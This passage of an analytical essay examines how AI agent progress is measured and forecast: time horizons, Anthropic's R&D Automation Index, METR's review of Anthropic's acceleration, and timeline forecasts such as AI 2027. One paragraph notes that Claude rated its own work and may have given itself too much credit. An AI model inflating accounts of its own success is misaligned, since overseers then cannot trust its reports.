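Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The curves fitted to OpenAI's rates for March and October also show slow growth, from 13 to 16 minutes. But the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold over those seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months in METR's latest update, but the gap is much smaller than at 80%. The 50% figures are also better supported, since an 80% horizon of 16 minutes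 is far shorter than tasks of two to eight hours.

Growth could look slow at 80% because some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length. Better models don't prevent these failures, so they make up a larger share of the remaining failures as agents improve. Growth could also look slow if tasks of a given length have become harder. OpenAI says its researchers increasingly delegate longer, higher-level tasks, so their short tasks may have become more demanding too.

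Even with these corrections, Naam still has a strong argument against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job one can safely hand over to an agent. But the corrections weaken his claim that agents' real abilities are dozens of times smaller than benchmarks imply, because the two kinds of horizon measure both human time and success differently.

### The share of work that Claude leads

A success rate covers only the tasks that people delegate. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its models do. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of that work, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In its example, Claude diagnosed the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether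 to put it into use.

This resembles level 4 of Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, at which a system leads the work while a person gives guidance. It is not full autonomy because a person still supervises and, in the pipeline example, makes the final decision.

The index weights each task by human working time, so that many small jobs don't count for more than one large one. If Claude led 10 one-hour tasks while people led a 40-hour project, Claude would have led 10 of the 11 tasks but only 20% of the work. But hours don't measure importance. Choosing the right experiment may take an afternoon and matter more than a month of routine programming.

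Claude supplied some of the ratings itself and may have given itself too much credit. In February, it appeared to lead less than 1% of the work. Even if all of those ratings were mistakes, the same bias in August could hardly have produced 26%. The more serious risk is that the error rate changed, either because Anthropic used a different version of Claude or because newer work was harder to classify. To check, people could rate a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each task came from.

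Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore measure different things. If Anthropic's staff delegated twice as many tasks to Claude and it succeeded equally often, the share of work it led would rise but its success rate would stay the same. Agents could also succeed at every task people gave them and still lead very little of a company's work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Having AI do a larger share of the work doesn't necessarily speed up progress, because the remaining human work may hold everything up. METR examined the pace of progress directly at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and saw data on unreleased models, staffing and computing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its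 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that the company's progress on well-specified tasks has been roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

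The newsletter thezvi notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Someone with access only to public models would have seen less acceleration.

The choice of models and methods matters even more. METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this value may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. OpenAI's data fit a milder acceleration. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates a rise of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024.

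If Lewis is right that a one-point gain on the index doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, "1.9 times as fast" describes growth in the score, not in ability.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and guesses the share at about 80%. If progress went from one unit a year to two, AI would account for about 0.8 of the added unit. METR calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research.

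The staff's own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls and interviews, people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People may overestimate such gains, but the staff's estimates and the lower figure can also both be right. If AI makes half of a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

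Naam reports a rival explanation from economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, which may be easier than advancing the frontier. METR's finding on training compute rules out only one version of the input explanation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. The two explanations could overlap, because money spent on running coding agents is an additional input that pays for AI assistance.

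Outsiders can't settle the matter from the public evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as commercially necessary and said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement that the evidence supports them. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

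METR's access to internal data also let it check Anthropic's judgments about its safety levels. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the company's public August risk report understated how much its AI development was accelerating at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. As with the thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons, careful people with access to internal data can disagree about whether a model has reached a level.

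### Use outside AI companies

Researchers at an AI company know unusually well what agents can do and have generous access to them. Anthropic (2026) studied a broader group of users in its Economic Index, using conversations with Claude from November 2025. Anthropic had Claude estimate, from anonymised transcripts, how complex each task was, how much autonomy the user allowed, whether Claude succeeded, what skills the task required and whether it was for work, study or personal use.

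Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, as it does on METR's tasks. This is evidence that the pattern isn't limited to programming benchmarks. How steeply success falls is harder to compare, because users can choose long tasks they expect to work and can correct Claude along the way. Claude also rated its own success, and the conversations may not have shown whether its advice worked when someone followed it.

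Accounting for success rates changes estimates of which jobs AI could affect. Anthropic calculated the share of each occupation that Claude can perform by counting the tasks people bring to it, then weighting each task by Claude's success rate and the task's importance in the job. Claude did well across large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. If people try Claude on many of an occupation's tasks but often get poor results, that occupation would score lower than a simple count of tasks suggests.

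### Why use can lag behind ability

These records show how much autonomy users allow, which can be much less than a system could handle. When Claude asked whether to deploy its repaired pipeline, the record showed a person making the final decision, though Claude might have deployed the fix correctly without asking. An engineer might still prefer to keep that decision, because delegating it would save little time and a bad deployment could be expensive.

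Checking the results also takes time. OpenAI's agents produce 5.7 workdays of activity per researcher per day, so if checking each workday of activity took 84 minutes, it would fill a researcher's eight-hour day. People could then let agents run longer only by checking less or checking faster, even if the agents could do more.

OpenAI's mathematical results show that checking is necessary. In October, the company published a large set of results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day, it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after finding that a sign error undermined an argument and work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI.

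Security rules can quickly reduce how much a model is used, even when it hasn't become less capable. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and other models took up most of the freed capacity. Someone judging Astra by how much work it did that week might have concluded that it had become less capable, when the drop came from signs that it was more capable than its safeguards allowed for.

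People also delegate tasks that agents can't do reliably. OpenAI's researchers kept giving agents tasks of four to eight hours in October, although the agents failed at about two-thirds of them when working alone. This can still be sensible when an attempt takes little of the researcher's time and a failure is easy to spot. The length of the tasks people delegate therefore shows what they consider worth trying, and those tasks can be longer or shorter than the ones an agent can do reliably.

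## Forecasters' estimates of the distance between milestones

Records of use describe only agents that already exist, so a forecaster estimating how far off a later milestone is has to list what today's systems still lack and guess how long each improvement will take. A forecast published with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, presented its list and time estimates openly enough for others to check.

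### The benchmarks-and-gaps method

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines its milestone, a "superhuman coder", as an AI system that does the programming in AI research but doesn't have to choose what to research. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

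The method has three steps:

1. Estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that a program scores. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve in eight hours per task. The best AI score was then about 0.6, and a logistic curve through past records reached 1.5 in 2026.
2. List the differences between RE-Bench and the real job, estimate how many months of progress each would take at the pace of 2024, and add the months together.
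3. Convert the total into calendar time, allowing for AI that speeds up AI research along the way.

Each gap starts where the previous one ends, so a system that crosses the third gap must still meet the first two conditions. The table gives the median estimates in months. The column for FutureSearch, a forecasting company, combines two forecasters' estimates.

| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
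|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger codebases | change over 20,000 lines in files totalling over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Less feedback | work from a vague description, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
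| Specialization | do the actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | reach the required number and speed of copies | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | anything else the job requires | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The calendar time is shorter than these sums. The model assumes that better algorithms and more computing power each account for half of AI progress. If AI made algorithms improve three times as fast while computing power grew at its old rate, the overall rate of progress would double, and Lifland's 42.5 months would take about 21. A programming error exaggerated this effect. In one example, the code would have used a speedup of 3.06 where the forecasters intended 1.87. They later estimated that the error had moved the median by about nine months.

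### Where the estimates come from

The estimate for longer tasks has the most data behind it. Lifland guessed that a system that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of about 2.5 hours. A working month of 160 hours is six doublings longer. The middle of his range for the doubling time was three months, so six doublings would take 18 months.

The codebase estimate relies more on judgement. Lifland treated the larger codebase as a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings of three months each. He then halved the result because nothing else about the task gets harder at this step. FutureSearch doubted that so few data points could support such a short estimate, and thought developers might have to generate new training data for projects of this size.

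The forecasters disagreed most about feedback. Jurkovic's reasoning implies a gap of 6 to 12 months, but the table gives 3 because the method sets the median at the geometric mean of the lower and upper bounds. Jurkovic chose bounds of 0.5 and 18 months, partly because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to others. Extending the range downwards therefore also lowered the median. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench consulted the scoring program 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, so losing access to it might hurt the agents more.

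More recent evidence favours the longer estimate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts agents' 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks at about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, where the writer had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. Together these figures imply a 40- to 60-fold difference, or between five and six doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 20 months of progress, close to FutureSearch's 18. However, some of those 20 months reflect other gaps, because company tasks differ from easily checked ones in more than feedback.

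Lifland and Jurkovic expected parallel projects and specialization to add little, because a system that can manage month-long projects in large codebases would already have most of the necessary skills. They based the cost estimate on how quickly AI prices had fallen. Lifland later found that he had mistakenly used speed and cost as the two targets instead of speed and the number of copies. Correcting this changes the estimate from 6.9 months to about 9 using one set of data and 22 using another.

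### Overlapping and missing gaps

Adding the gaps works only if each estimate leaves out progress that earlier ones already include. Suppose AI needs 18 months to handle month-long tasks and 24 months, from the same starting point, to work without supplied tests. If both abilities improve at once, a system has both after 24 months, so the second gap is 6 months. A forecaster who entered 24 months for the second gap would get a total of 42.

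Lifland and Jurkovic tried to subtract the overlap by judgement. Lifland, for example, assumed that a system able to complete huge coding projects would already have covered 50% to 90% of the distance to working with poor feedback. The forecast prints the same reasons for FutureSearch's estimates of 18.3 months for feedback and 14.7 months for unknown gaps. This could be an editing mistake, but if the reasons do apply to both, some of the combined 33 months are counted twice.

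The list can also leave out important gaps. People tend to notice an ability only when a system lacks it, as Andon Labs did when its AI shop manager, Luna, failed to look up its own attendance policy. The entry for unknown gaps allows for such omissions, but no measurement supports its size. The simulation also gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, on the assumption that if one proves harder than expected, the others probably will too. This makes very short and very long totals more likely, but it doesn't account for gaps missing from the list.

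### How the milestones and dates have moved

In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate using the method was December 2028. He changed the model the following month in response to criticism, mainly to account better for diminishing returns to research, and the median moved to March 2030. The most likely years were still 2027 and 2028, but the forecast had a long tail of late dates, which made the median later. The title *AI 2027* therefore did not mean that its authors thought 2027 more likely than not.

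The forecasters at the AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and adopted a new milestone, the automated coder. It is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The forecasters describe the automated coder as somewhat weaker than the superhuman coder, so part of any difference between the old and new dates comes from the change in definition.

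The new model extrapolated METR's time horizons to a required length that the forecasters chose. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the milestone about six months closer at his estimated doubling time of four months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so about a third of the change came from his new opinion of what the job requires. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

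The group still considered it unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) therefore added estimates based on AI company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest uplift estimate assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

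The result depends heavily on the starting value:

| Current uplift | Source of the value | Months to an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | upper figure from a METR study, which METR thought too low | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | average in Anthropic's staff survey of April 2026 | 13 |

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people used their judgement to choose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. A reader also objected that speeding up human programmers by any amount would not show that AI could program without them.

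The latest forecast, from 10 November, is for a harder milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, which also has to decide which experiments are worth running. It exists roughly when a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

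METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the group's models, had put the chance of that by November at less than 4%. But METR gave a wide range for the total speedup. If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6, and the lower value would have been much less surprising under Kokotajlo's forecast.

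The simple extrapolations in the update put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of them use data from Anthropic, so they aren't independent. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### An expert panel with a later date

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.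 An expert with both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, because the date applies only to the 80% of cases in which it arrives this century.

The milestone's definition explains much of the distance between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder. A system could replace every programmer at an AI company and still be worse than good lawyers or accountants at their work. Definitions explain much less of the disagreement about AI that can do all white-collar work. The AI Futures Project requires such a system to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is about as demanding as the panel's condition. The project still sees a substantial chance of such a system arriving before 2028.

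Much of the remaining disagreement is about what happens once AI can do research. In a survey reported by METR (2025), experts thought progress would more likely than not accelerate threefold if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Timing also contributes to the disagreement, because the institute surveyed its panel about six months before METR's report on Anthropic.

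The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for AI that can do all tasks and 2116 for AI that can fully automate all occupations. Wesney attributes this gap to the definition. But occupations consist of tasks, so a system that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore seems to reflect how people imagine the two questions more than the distance between two capability levels.

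### Forecasts against results

AI systems can quickly reach a score that looks distant, as they did on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In between, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the benchmark, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The correction explains little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole set would be only about 9% on the sound problems.

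Experts have underestimated progress in programming as well. On one coding benchmark, the median expert expected a score of 14% for 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. These results are a reason to expect the panel's dates to move earlier, but they are weaker evidence about its AGI date than about its benchmark forecasts, because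 a system can saturate a benchmark without being able to do a job.

Some forecasts have instead been too high. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the best 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the actual score was 81%. The score had started at 72%, and some forecasters expected it to climb quickly to the benchmark's ceiling of around 90%, as scores often do once they start rising.

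Progress was also slower at first than *AI 2027* predicted. In February 2026 its authors estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so changes that took ten months in the scenario took about 15. Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and the construction of data centres. AI's speedup of software research was only 17% of the predicted value, although revenue was at 80% and later exceeded the prediction. The speedup figure is low partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

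By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year. In November, the group calculated from METR's findings that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The February and November figures measure closely related things, so either AI's contribution grew very quickly in nine months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.
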